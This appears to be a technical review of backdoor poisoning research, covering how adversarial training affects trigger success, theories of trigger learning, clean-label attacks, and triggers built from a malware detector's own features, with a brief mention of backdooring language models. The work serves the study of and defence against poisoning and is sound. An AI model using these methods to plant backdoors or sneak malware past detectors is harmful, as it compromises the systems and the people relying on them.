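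In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition causes adversarial examples. Feature directions in superposition overlap, so an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features and the overlaps add up to a large change in the target feature. In toy networks, more superposition made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In the image classifier ResNet18, they could measure superposition only indirectly, through how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations, but the results were consistent with those from the toy networks.

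Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy set-up, in which a network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Thirty of the features were thirty times larger than the other 70. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small ones, even at settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The experiment uses small size as a proxy for fragility, and the network reconstructs its input rather than classifying it, so the result is at most suggestive for real classifiers.

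Under both accounts, a faint pattern can fool an unpoisoned network. In the first, the pattern resembles faint regularities in the data, while in the second, it relies on overlaps between directions the network already has.

### Two other properties that resemble stability

A feature can be stable without being essential to a class. Grass is a stable feature of many cow photographs because it survives any small change to the pixels, but it is incidental, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. Every arbitrary trigger is also incidental, because only the attacker connects it to the label, but that doesn't make it fragile.

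A backdoor can also persist through further training. This depends on changes to the weights rather than to the image, so a trigger that tolerates a lot of image noise might still be easy for a defender to train away.

*BELT* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of robustness to changes in the input. A network is robust if its correct predictions survive small changes, and a backdoor is robust if it still responds when the trigger changes slightly. An experiment from 2020 suggested that improving the first kind makes a network more vulnerable to backdoors.

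### A weak trigger that adversarial training made strong

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, planted a deliberately weak backdoor by adding a small patch to the bottom-right corner of images from the target class and leaving the labels correct. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they did not make the images harder to recognise. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 21 by 21 for ImageNet. They poisoned 5% of the training examples, then trained one network normally and one adversarially. Each step of adversarial training finds a small change to an image that makes the network more likely to misclassify it, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, no pixel could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

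| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The effect persisted across variations of the attack. On CIFAR-10, trigger success rose from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel trigger, and from 31.4% to 95.1% with a patch in a randomly chosen corner. With only 1% of the data poisoned, it rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. A different defence, which trains the network so that its resistance can be proved mathematically, also raised trigger success, from 81.8% to 100% on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, though clean accuracy fell to about 51%.

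Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features and more on stable ones, and that a patch is a stable feature correlated with the target label. Without the fragile features that also predict the label, the network is more likely to use the patch.

Their direct evidence is thin. They computed saliency maps, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, for one ImageNet picture with and without the trigger. The adversarially trained network's maps followed shapes a person would recognise. In the reviews released by NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, one reviewer called this explanation too weak because it rested on a single image. Another was satisfied that the trade-off was real but wanted its source explored further. In its overall assessment, NeurIPS suggested a more modest claim, that robust models rely on different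 features and so tend to pick up triggers that agree with the label.

A saliency map can show that the two networks are sensitive to different parts of a picture. Showing that this difference causes the backdoor to succeed would require changing the features available to the network and testing whether trigger success changes too. One of Weng and colleagues' own results also fits the explanation badly. Adding layers that filter noise from the network's activations, without adversarial training, raised trigger success on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy under attack stayed at 0%. This effect may not generalize, since the same layers lowered trigger success on MNIST, but something other than resistance to attack can evidently make a trigger easier to learn.

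They offer a counterexample themselves. Their trigger sets the blue channel of a few pixels to zero, which is hard for a person to notice, and they describe it as based on non-robust features. Adversarial training nonetheless raised its success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. They conclude that a trigger does not have to be visible and high-level to work on a robust network.

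However, "non-robust" here means hard for people to see, and this trigger may well be stable by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Reducing a pixel's blue value from 100 to zero changes it by more than twelve times what the training allowed. The adversary could not erase such a trigger, or add it to a clean image, except where the image already had very little blue. So the blue-channel result counts against an explanation based on what humans recognise, but it is compatible with one based on the size of the change.

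Later theory gives some support to the general idea. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2025) studied images made of patches, a few with a strong feature and many with a weak one, as in the pixel and block above. They proved that a two-layer network mainly learns the weak features under ordinary training, and that adversarial training suppresses those and strengthens the strong ones. Their theorem is about clean data, but if it carries over to poisoned data, adversarial training should make a high-contrast patch more effective as a trigger and a faint pattern spread over the whole image less effective.

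### Stable triggers are not always hard to remove

Weng and colleagues also tested defences and found that a trigger that small pixel changes do not disturb can still be easy to remove once a defender can reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the network, then retrains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, this defence left a complicated watermark trigger with a 39.3% success rate in an ordinary network but only 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, it cut the simple patch's success rate from 99.9% to 0%.

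Methods that look for poisoned images in the training data did worse. One removes images whose activations are unusual for their class. On CIFAR-10 with a dirty-label patch and ordinary training, 81.6% of the images it removed were poisoned. With the clean-label patch and adversarial training, 50.1% were. As a reviewer pointed out, the poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, so removing images of that class at random would have done equally well. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the method was again close to chance.

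In both sets of tests, Weng and colleagues compared dirty-label poisoning under ordinary training with clean-label poisoning under adversarial training, so the differences could come from the type of poisoning or the type of training.

### Which changes the network trains against

A reviewer had asked for results at intermediate strengths of adversarial training. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the strength of the training and the kind of change the adversary could make to an image. Pixel-value training, which Weng and colleagues had used, limits how far each pixel's value can change. Spatial training lets the adversary move pixels, which bends the picture slightly.

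Gao and colleagues first reproduced the trade-off for a clean-label checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10. As the budget for changing pixel values grew, the trigger's success rate rose, reaching 100% at a budget of 12. At 16 the trigger almost stopped working, though clean accuracy had fallen to around 70%. Gao and colleagues therefore call the earlier finding incomplete. The size of the change cannot fully explain why the trigger failed, since a change of 16 is far too small to erase a high-contrast checkerboard.

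Spatial training was much more effective against the patch. The table also includes a whole-image trigger called Blended, which mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the photograph. Each pixel becomes (1 − α)x + αt, where x is its value in the photograph, t is its value in the Hello Kitty picture and α is 0.1, so no pixel value changes by more than about 25.

| Trigger and training | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
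|---|---|---|
| Patch, ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch, worst-case bending | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Patch, random bending | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended, ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended, worst-case pixel changes | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended, random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Swapping the two training methods mostly fails. The patch still worked after pixel-value training at moderate budgets, and Blended still worked about 80% of the time after spatial training. The toy table shows the same pattern, with pixel changes flipping the faint block and a shift losing the single pixel. Making the Hello Kitty picture less faint should make it more stable, and in the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues found that it does. With a budget of 8, pixel-value training nearly eliminated the backdoor for α up to 0.15 but only weakened it at 0.2.

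A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the trigger a less reliable clue to the label. If the allowed changes can erase a trigger, the network keeps training on poisoned images that have the attacker's label but no usable trigger. If the changes can also imitate the trigger, the network trains on clean images that seem to carry the trigger but have their correct labels. If the changes can do neither, adversarial training leaves the link between trigger and label intact. Random changes are less effective because they only occasionally erase or imitate the trigger.

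Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of change and cut the success rate of every attack in the preprint to below 6% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to about 82%. The defence weakens as the attacker poisons more data. In the journal version, it no longer fully stopped the patch attack when 5% or 10% of the examples were poisoned.

So the trade-off that Weng and colleagues found is real, but it depends on their use of a patch, correct labels and a moderate limit on pixel values. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still summarises the literature as finding that resistance to certain adversarial attacks, though not necessarily all, may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

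### Attacking the triggered images directly

The experiments so far measure whether a network learns a trigger while it is trained to resist small changes. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, also ran a more direct test. They trained a network normally on poisoned data, then attacked the poisoned images to see whether a small change would stop the network from giving the attacker's label.

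With a budget of 2 per pixel, most clean images flipped to a wrong class. Images with a patch mostly kept the attacker's label, while images with a faint whole-image trigger flipped about as easily as clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger put the patch images in Category A, which is easy to identify, and the whole-image ones in Category B, whose triggers they describe as "subtly entangled with the benign features". They then filtered the training data by deleting the images that were hard to flip. The middle column below shows the poisoning rate after filtering, which started at 10% (50% of the target class for the clean-label attack). The last column shows a separate test, in which they trained adversarially on all the poisoned data with a budget of 8.

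| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share after filtering | Success after adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13% | 100% |
| Trojan patch | 0.06% | 100% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.00% | 99.97% |
| IAB, stripes that vary by image | 0.32% | 99.83% |
| Blended | 10.04% | 3.37% |
| SSBA, faint and different for each image | 10.49% | 7.57% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 11.52% | 3.61% |

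Both measurements give the same set of stable triggers. Stable and fragile triggers separated almost as clearly on small ImageNet-style pictures and German traffic signs. The exceptions there were milder, with adversarial training leaving Blended at 13.73% and the clean-label patch at 69.59%.

A network can learn a fragile trigger almost perfectly, even though tiny changes in the image disrupt it. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained normally on the filtered CIFAR-10 data, which still contained nearly all the images with faint triggers, Blended, SSBA and WaNet each succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. The IAB result also shows that a stable trigger need not be a fixed pattern.

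The evidence does not fully support the word "entangled". Zhao and Wressnegger show that images with faint triggers are about as easy to flip as clean images, but they do not measure whether the network represents the trigger with the same neurons or directions as ordinary content. An image is easy to flip if it lies close to the boundary between two classes, and a weak signal in a completely separate direction could put it there.

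The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the same pattern for other ways of making training more robust, such as privacy protections that limit what the network can memorise. These methods make invisible triggers harder to plant and often reduce clean accuracy.

### Are triggers just fragile features?

A trigger resembles a fragile feature in that a change that looks meaningless to a person makes the network switch to a chosen class. The two can also resemble each other inside a poisoned network. Zhao and Wressnegger cite work by Mu's group in which adversarial examples for a poisoned network were mostly classified as the attacker's chosen class. Mu's group attributed this to a similarity between the perturbations and the trigger.

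The definitions don't support treating triggers and fragile features as the same, though. A fragile feature has to be useful, and an arbitrary trigger is useless on clean data because it never appears there. On poisoned data it is useful, but Ilyas and colleagues' measure averages over all inputs, so it gives a rare feature a low score even if the feature is perfectly reliable. Suppose that 1% of the examples carry the trigger, that all of these have label +1, and that the two labels are equally common overall. The trigger's usefulness is then √(0.01/0.99), or about 0.1. The single pixel in the toy example scored 0.8, although it was wrong one time in ten and the trigger is never wrong.

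Many triggers are stable under the changes that define most adversarial examples. A patch covers few pixels but can change each of them by nearly the full range, so it is stable if an adversary can change each pixel by at most 8 intensity levels. If the adversary could instead replace any nine pixels, it could paste or erase a 3 by 3 patch, and the patch would count as fragile. Faint whole-image patterns come much closer to being fragile, because they are similar in size to ordinary adversarial perturbations and adversarial training removes them in much the same way.

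### Why fragile does not mean reused

On the available evidence, high-contrast patches are stable under small changes to pixel values but fragile under slight bending of the image. The reverse is true of faint blended patterns. Gao and colleagues report that WaNet's warping is fragile under both. A trigger's stability does not show whether the network could respond to it before the poisoning, because there are examples of both stable and fragile triggers among the features a network already had and among those it learned.

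| | Clean network already responds | Poisoning creates most of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under small pixel changes | Antlers, tennis balls | Corner patch |
| Fragile under small pixel changes | Ordinary adversarial perturbation | WaNet |

None of these studies attacked antlers or tennis balls directly, so their placement is inferred from their being large, recognisable objects. WaNet belongs on the right because Tao and colleagues found no natural counterpart to it. Fragility is therefore not a sign that a backdoor uses features from the clean data.

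Adversarial training also affects natural and planted patches differently. Tao and colleagues' natural patches had to be larger after it, while Weng and colleagues' planted patch became more effective. A natural patch relies on sensitivities the network already has, many of which are fragile, and adversarial training removes the fragile ones. An attacker who poisons the data can train the network to respond in a new way to a stable pattern.

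*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a simplified neuron that can learn a quadratic feature, and shows that poisoning creates a trigger detector. The detector's weight is proportional to πA², where π is the poisoned share of the data and A is the size of the change the trigger makes along the learned feature. On a triggered input, the detector's contribution to the margin is proportional to πA⁴. Doubling the size of the trigger therefore multiplies its effect by sixteen, and a trigger half the size needs sixteen times as much poison for the same effect. In this model, the detector is new whether the trigger is large or small, but a larger trigger makes it respond more strongly, so cancelling the response would presumably take a larger disturbance.

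## How training builds the response to a trigger

A network with a backdoor has learned both the ordinary task and the attacker's exception to it. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when a learner has enough capacity to fit both. Their theory covers which functions a learner can represent. Later work studies how training produces those functions, which makes it possible to distinguish new features from reused ones.

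### Room for an exception

Manoj and Blum consider two classes and a rule h* that gives every input its correct label. The attacker may only alter inputs in ways that leave the correct label unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does. The attacker adds altered examples from the non-target class to the training data, mislabelled as the target class. The learner then picks, from a set H of possible classifiers, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the poisoned training data.

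The memorization capacity of H is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the learner can label arbitrarily without affecting accuracy on the main task. More precisely, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in H gives all the inputs in each set their assigned label and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. Memorization capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is.

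For backdoors, the relevant sets are those the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs from the non-target class. Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists, and that if it is zero, no attack can meet their conditions. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once. For the trigger to work on a share 1 − ε of inputs with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to poison a number of examples of the order of

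(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This formula does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. That agrees with the finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, about 250, was enough to backdoor language models. But the number given by the formula also grows with the model's flexibility, while the number of documents did not, so the formula probably overstates how many poisoned examples large models need.

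A linear classifier has room to learn a trigger when the clean data leave some input directions unused. Manoj and Blum show that if inputs have d coordinates but the clean data vary along only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s. In the smallest example, every clean input is (a, 0), with a between −2 and −1 for the negative class and between 1 and 2 for the positive class. The attacker sets the second coordinate to 1 on some negative inputs and labels them positive.

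| Input | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Clean, (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Triggered, (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 |

The second weight has no effect on clean inputs, so the learner can use it for the trigger without losing accuracy on them. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are free, because if d is large enough compared with s, a random direction lies mostly outside the clean data and works with high probability. But if the clean data fill a solid convex region and the boundary has to pass through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any other boundary would misclassify some clean inputs.

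Manoj and Blum describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one", which suggests that training adds a rule on top of the main task. This is literally true in the linear example. If training started from zero weights and used only clean data, the second weight would stay at zero, so the poisoned data creates the whole connection from trigger to label, much as in case B of the worked example.

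However, capacity is defined only by inputs and outputs, so a deep network could implement the same exception by feeding the trigger into its existing evidence for the target class, as in case C. Spare capacity also means that clean data do not determine the response to triggered inputs. A network trained on clean data will still respond to them in some way, and if that response happens to suit an attacker, the network has a natural backdoor.

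### The trigger is learned early

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, found that classifiers learned to respond to triggers before they finished learning to classify clean images. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). After 10 epochs, the BadNets patch worked every time, while accuracy on clean images was 71% and later rose to 94%. Across the 13 attacks they tracked this way, triggers succeeded at least 93% of the time by epoch 10, with clean accuracy between 68% and 82%.

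| Attack | Clean accuracy, epoch 10 | Trigger success, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 100 | Linearity, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 71% | 100% | 72° | 79° | 0.99 |
| Blended | 78% | 100% | 61° | 73° | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 82% | 95% | 62° | 65° | 0.82 |
| Composite | 82% | 93% | 40° | 43° | 0.68 |
| No backdoor | 78% | | 31° | 42° | 0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between two gradients, one averaged over a batch of clean inputs and the other over a batch of triggered ones. A gradient is the direction in the space of weights along which the error rises fastest. If the angle is 90°, a small change to the weights that reduces the error on one batch leaves the error on the other unchanged. They treat about 70° as close enough to 90° in practice and conclude that the backdoor and the main task hardly interfere.

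The 70° standard is generous, since the cosine of 70° is 0.34, whereas two random directions in a network with millions of weights would almost always be within a fraction of a degree of 90°. Because the angles are below 90°, a small step that improves clean performance should also slightly strengthen the backdoor. Even so, only the BadNets patch met the 70° standard at epoch 10, and seven of the 13 attacks met it at epoch 100.

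The differences between attacks are more informative than the threshold. Composite triggers, which combine ordinary image content, gave an angle close to that of the network with no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also planted patches that worked only on images from one chosen class, so the network had to recognise both the patch and the class. For these backdoors, the angle was 47° to 50°. The angle seems to fall when a backdoor depends on features the main task uses, which suggests an ordinary patch depends on them less. But the gradients cover all the weights together, so the angle can't show whether the separation is in the detector or the readout.

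The last column, linearity, shows how well a straight line predicts the change in neurons' outputs when noise is added to their inputs, with 1 for a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues measured it for the 3% of neurons that triggered inputs activate most. They argue that triggers drive these neurons to large values, where the usual activation function is linear because it outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The method selects strongly active neurons, which tend to behave linearly anyway, so high scores are less surprising than they look. A neuron could be strongly active because poisoning gave it a new function or because the trigger exploits its old one.

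A network can learn the trigger early without learning it separately from the clean task. By epoch 10, the network with the patch already had about three quarters of its final clean accuracy, so the two tasks overlapped in time. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) followed six attacks and found that the course of training depended on the attack.

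A trigger learned early in one part of a network can still be learned later in another. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that adds a shallow branch to a deep network. The shallow branch fits the trigger sooner, which leaves the deep branch little remaining error to learn from. Without further intervention, though, the deep branch eventually memorises the trigger as well.

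### Why the backdoor persists

Zhang and colleagues explain persistence by treating the backdoor and the main task as two tasks learned one after the other. Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor stage, θ_c the weights after the clean stage, and x a triggered input. If the weights do not move far, the network's output f is approximately

f(x, θ_c) = f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b).

The last term is the effect of clean training on the triggered output. Zhang and colleagues assume that clean training moves the weights at right angles to ∇f, which makes this term zero. The two outputs are then equal, and the backdoor survives.

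The theorem concludes that the response to the trigger stays the same during clean training, but this nearly restates its assumption that clean training does not affect the response. The measured angles don't establish that assumption, because they compare two error gradients at one moment, while the assumption concerns the total movement of the weights over the clean stage.

Exact orthogonality fails even in the linear example. Suppose clean training raises the first weight from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the trigger's weight at 3. The score of the triggered input (−2, 1) drops from 1 to 0 because that input still contains the ordinary evidence a = −2, just as a photograph of a dog still shows the dog after a trigger is added. The attack no longer clears the threshold, even though the trigger's weight has not changed.

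A further theorem does not require the exact assumption. If r is the network's average squared error on triggered inputs before clean training, and c is the average squared change that clean training makes to its outputs on those inputs, then the error after clean training is at most 2r + 2c. The backdoor is guaranteed to persist only when c is small, and the size of c depends on how much the gradients for clean and triggered inputs overlap.

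Zhang and colleagues trained a network for 10 epochs on data poisoned with the BadNets patch, then for another 100 epochs on clean data alone. The patch still worked 100% of the time, and clean accuracy reached 91%. At least for this trigger, the network did not need to keep seeing poisoned examples to keep responding to it.

### Fixed features and learned ones

The approximation in the persistence theorem comes from the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network as linear in its weights near some starting point θ₀:

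f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀), where φ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀).

The entries of φ(x) act as features of the input. They stay fixed throughout training, which changes only how much weight each one gets. In this regime, a backdoor can therefore only reweight existing features. Because the theory assumes that backdoors reuse features, it cannot be used as evidence that they do.

Zhang and colleagues also start their approximation at θ_b, after the network has learned the backdoor, so their fixed features include any learned during the poisoned epochs. Their theory therefore addresses how a backdoor survives and leaves unexplained how the network learned it.

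*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* compares fixed and learned features in a simplified neuron. The neuron's response to the trigger grows with πA⁴, where π is the poisoned share and A is the size of the trigger. Switching off the learned detector leaves only a linear response, which grows with πA². If the attacker cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth, keeping the same response takes a trigger about 3.2 times as large with the learned detector and ten times as large without it.

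A random fixed feature barely helps the trigger work, because in d dimensions its expected squared overlap with the trigger is only 1/d of the maximum. In a test with 1% poisoning, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. The test used artificial data with the same means and covariances as two MNIST digits. An ordinary neural network also needed a smaller trigger when training could change its features than when they were fixed.

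The theory's main weakness is that it assumes the learned direction matches the trigger instead of deriving the match. When the direction was learned by gradient descent, training turned the feature only partly towards the trigger, reaching between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum overlap.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a linear classifier trained with squared error, a trigger of a given size has the most influence along the direction in which the clean data vary least. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same pattern. The formulas in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* also imply this, although its text states the opposite. Manoj and Blum's free directions are the extreme case, in which the clean data do not vary at all. Triggers in these models therefore work best along directions where the clean data offer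 the least to reuse.

Flynn and colleagues also found that a trigger can be too strong during training. They kept the test trigger at a fixed size and varied the size α of the training trigger. In their linear theory, the weight that the classifier learns for the trigger is proportional to

α / (B + Cα²),

where B and C depend on the data and the poisoning rate. With B = C = 1, this is 0.4 at α = 0.5, peaks at 0.5 when α = 1, and falls to about 0.1 at α = 10. A huge training trigger needs only a small weight to get its label right, and that weight is then too small for a weaker trigger at test time. This doesn't conflict with the fourth-power rule, which assumes that the attacker uses the same size in training and at test.

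### Filters that learn the trigger

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) derives how a trigger detector forms in a two-layer network whose filters each scan all the patches of an image. One patch holds a class feature, one of K possible vectors, and the others hold noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger vector v and changes the label.

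A filter's response to a patch is the inner product of its weights and the patch. Clean training data doesn't contain the trigger v, so no update moves the filters towards it. Li and Liu prove that the network then becomes accurate, but the trigger almost never works. Poisoned examples add a term along v to each update, and the filters' response to the trigger grows until both clean accuracy and trigger success are high. Under their conditions, the response to the trigger therefore comes entirely from the poisoned examples.

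They describe training as a race between the trigger and the class features. In their network, a small response g to the trigger grows at a rate proportional to π‖v‖²g², where π is again the poisoned share and ‖v‖ is the size of the trigger relative to a class feature. Because growth depends on g², a response that starts out larger has a big advantage, and the starting response is itself proportional to ‖v‖. The time needed to learn the trigger is therefore proportional to 1/(π‖v‖³). Each class feature appears in a share 1/K of the images and takes a time proportional to K. The trigger's speed relative to a class feature is thus roughly

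πK‖v‖³.

With 100 class features and 1% poisoning, a trigger the same size as a class feature is learned about as fast as a class feature, and a trigger twice that size is learned eight times as fast. With only 10 class features, each one is more common, so the larger trigger is learned only 0.8 times as fast as a class feature.

The full theorem requires πK‖v‖² to be large, so a backdoor needs some combination of many class features, a large trigger and a high poisoning rate. The poisoning rate must still be low enough not to spoil the class features. The trigger must be at most about as large as the noise, and the network must have many more weights than training examples.

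Two other assumptions affect whether the backdoor can reuse existing features. The trigger is at right angles to every class feature, which rules out a trigger that resembles the target class. The second layer has fixed weights and only adds up the filters' outputs, so poisoning can build a new detector in this network but not a new readout. The result proves that new detectors can form, but it provides little evidence about how often real backdoors have separate readouts.

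Li and Liu's experiments partly support the idea of a race. With the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and 5% poisoning, the error on poisoned images fell faster than the error on clean ones over the first five epochs. On MNIST, Li and Liu varied the size of the training set and the poisoning rate. The success rates below are grouped by the number of poisoned images, converted from their poisoning rates. Gaps mark numbers they did not test.

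| Training images | 80 poisoned | 120 poisoned | 160 poisoned | 200 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| 4,000 | 1.0% | 85.8% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| 6,000 | | 84.3% | | |
| 8,000 | 7.0% | | 98.9% | |
| 10,000 | | | | 99.3% |

Taken literally, the condition on πK‖v‖² implies that the same poisoned share is needed at every dataset size. With 4,000 or more training images, the results better fit a fixed number of poisoned images, as in Manoj and Blum's theorem. The networks trained on 2,000 images needed more poison, perhaps because a smaller dataset means fewer updates per epoch. More poison also made networks learn the trigger faster. With 10,000 images, raising the poisoned share from 2% to 10% halved the training time needed for the trigger to work reliably.

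### When the class already explains the label

The poisoned examples so far have had wrong labels, which the class features can't predict but the trigger can. In clean-label poisoning the labels are correct, so the class features predict them too. This makes it a good test of how much the trigger has to compete with the rest of the image.

Li and Liu's network uses the logistic loss, a standard measure of error. Under this loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin by which the network already favours the example's label. Suppose a photograph of a bird carries a trigger and the correct label, and its class features contribute a margin of 4. The expression then equals 0.018. If the trigger is instead on a photograph of a dog that the attacker has labelled "bird", and the dog's features give a margin of −4, the expression equals 0.982,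 so the
 photograph's influence is about 55 times as large.

At the start of training, all margins are near zero and both photographs have an influence of about 0.5. The network can therefore still learn a clean-label trigger if it does so quickly enough, but this becomes harder as it learns to recognise birds.

This would explain why Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack worked much better on images that were hard to recognise. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) gives the same explanation and uses it to build a stronger attack, which adds the trigger to target-class images that are already hard to learn. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) designs a trigger that meets both requirements. Some of the trigger's pixels carry an adversarial perturbation, which interferes with the features a network already uses, and the others carry a pattern that is easy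 to learn as a shortcut to the label.

Features learned beforehand seem to make a backdoor harder to learn. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, where only some of the data had labels. The attack was much less successful on the network that started from weights trained on clean ImageNet pictures, especially early in training. A network that already has good class features relies less on the trigger to classify images, though starting from pretrained weights also changes many other things.

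Simple clean-label triggers can still work despite competition from class features. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an effective clean-label attack with a fixed pattern that the attacker computes from a formula, without looking at the data or training a substitute model. The attack relies on the pattern shifting the network's features distinctively and consistently enough for the network to learn it despite the class content. The network can presumably learn a strong enough trigger before it has fit the labels using class features.

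### Clean-label triggers for malware detectors

The most striking contrast between new and existing features comes from malware detection. In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) attacked MalConv and AvastNet, two convolutional networks that read a program's raw bytes and classify it as malicious or benign. The attacker wants malware with the trigger to pass as benign. Their first trigger was a fixed sequence of random bytes, placed where it would not affect how a program ran.

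| Attack | Network | Poisoned share | Triggered malware that passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bytes, labels changed | MalConv | 30% | 91% |
| Fixed bytes, labels changed | AvastNet | 30% | 90% |
| Fixed bytes, correct labels | MalConv | 30% | 8.5% |
| Fixed bytes, correct labels | AvastNet | 5% | 39.4% |
| Existing features, correct labels | MalConv | 0.1% | 100% |

These are the best results for each attack. MalConv classified about 4% of malware as benign after an ordinary update without poison. Compared with that baseline, the clean-label attack with fixed bytes almost completely failed, even when 30% of the data carried the trigger. The attack worked somewhat better on AvastNet, but its success was erratic and did not reliably increase with more poison.

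D'Onghia and colleagues blame the pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response to each feature and may discard the weak response to the trigger bytes. Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of trigger worked on the same networks when the attacker changed the labels. The dirty-label attacker also controlled when training stopped, which may explain some of the gap between 91% and 8.5%, but probably doesn't explain all of it.

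They then built a trigger from MalConv's own features. They chose 13 values from the network's pooling layer and set a target for each, above its average for both malicious and benign programs. A search then found bytes that pushed each value to its target. The bytes could differ from program to program, as long as they produced the same pattern inside the network. After training on data that included only 32 poisoned programs, all correctly labeled, the network classified all 4,000 triggered malware samples in the test as benign.

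In this attack the network already computes the features, and poisoning only has to change which output they lead to. The trigger also produces a strong response from the start, which is a large advantage in a race like Li and Liu's. But the attack succeeded partly because D'Onghia and colleagues chose to poison benign programs that the current network mistook for malware, so the network still had a lot to learn from their labels. Without this choice, the attack needed slightly more poison to reach 100%.

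*FFCBA* (2025) proposes a related strategy for images. Its triggers resemble the natural features of their target class, so training on ordinary images of that class should help the network learn the triggers. The triggers must also be stronger than the natural features, or the network would not learn to rely on them.

But only some attackers can easily exploit existing features. The malware attack reached 100% success only when the attacker knew MalConv's exact weights. An attacker who knew the architecture and a fifth of the original training data had to train a substitute network, and the best trigger built with it worked 38% of the time with 3% poisoning. An attacker with no knowledge of the training data achieved at most 32%, with 9% poisoning. Evidently, the features that made the trigger so easy to learn were largely specific to one trained network, and a second network with the same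 architecture did not reproduce them closely enough.

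## How image classifiers represent a trigger

According to the theory, poisoning can create a trigger detector in a simplified network. To find one in a real classifier, researchers have to look at its activations, as Gu and colleagues did in the first BadNets experiments.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues started with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network read each digit as the next one up. The researchers drew the 16 filters in the network's first layer, and some appeared to recognise only the trigger.

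They found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They think this is partly because the sticker appears at many sizes and angles in the photographs, so the network may build its detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The trigger had no visible effect on the average activations of the other neurons in that layer.

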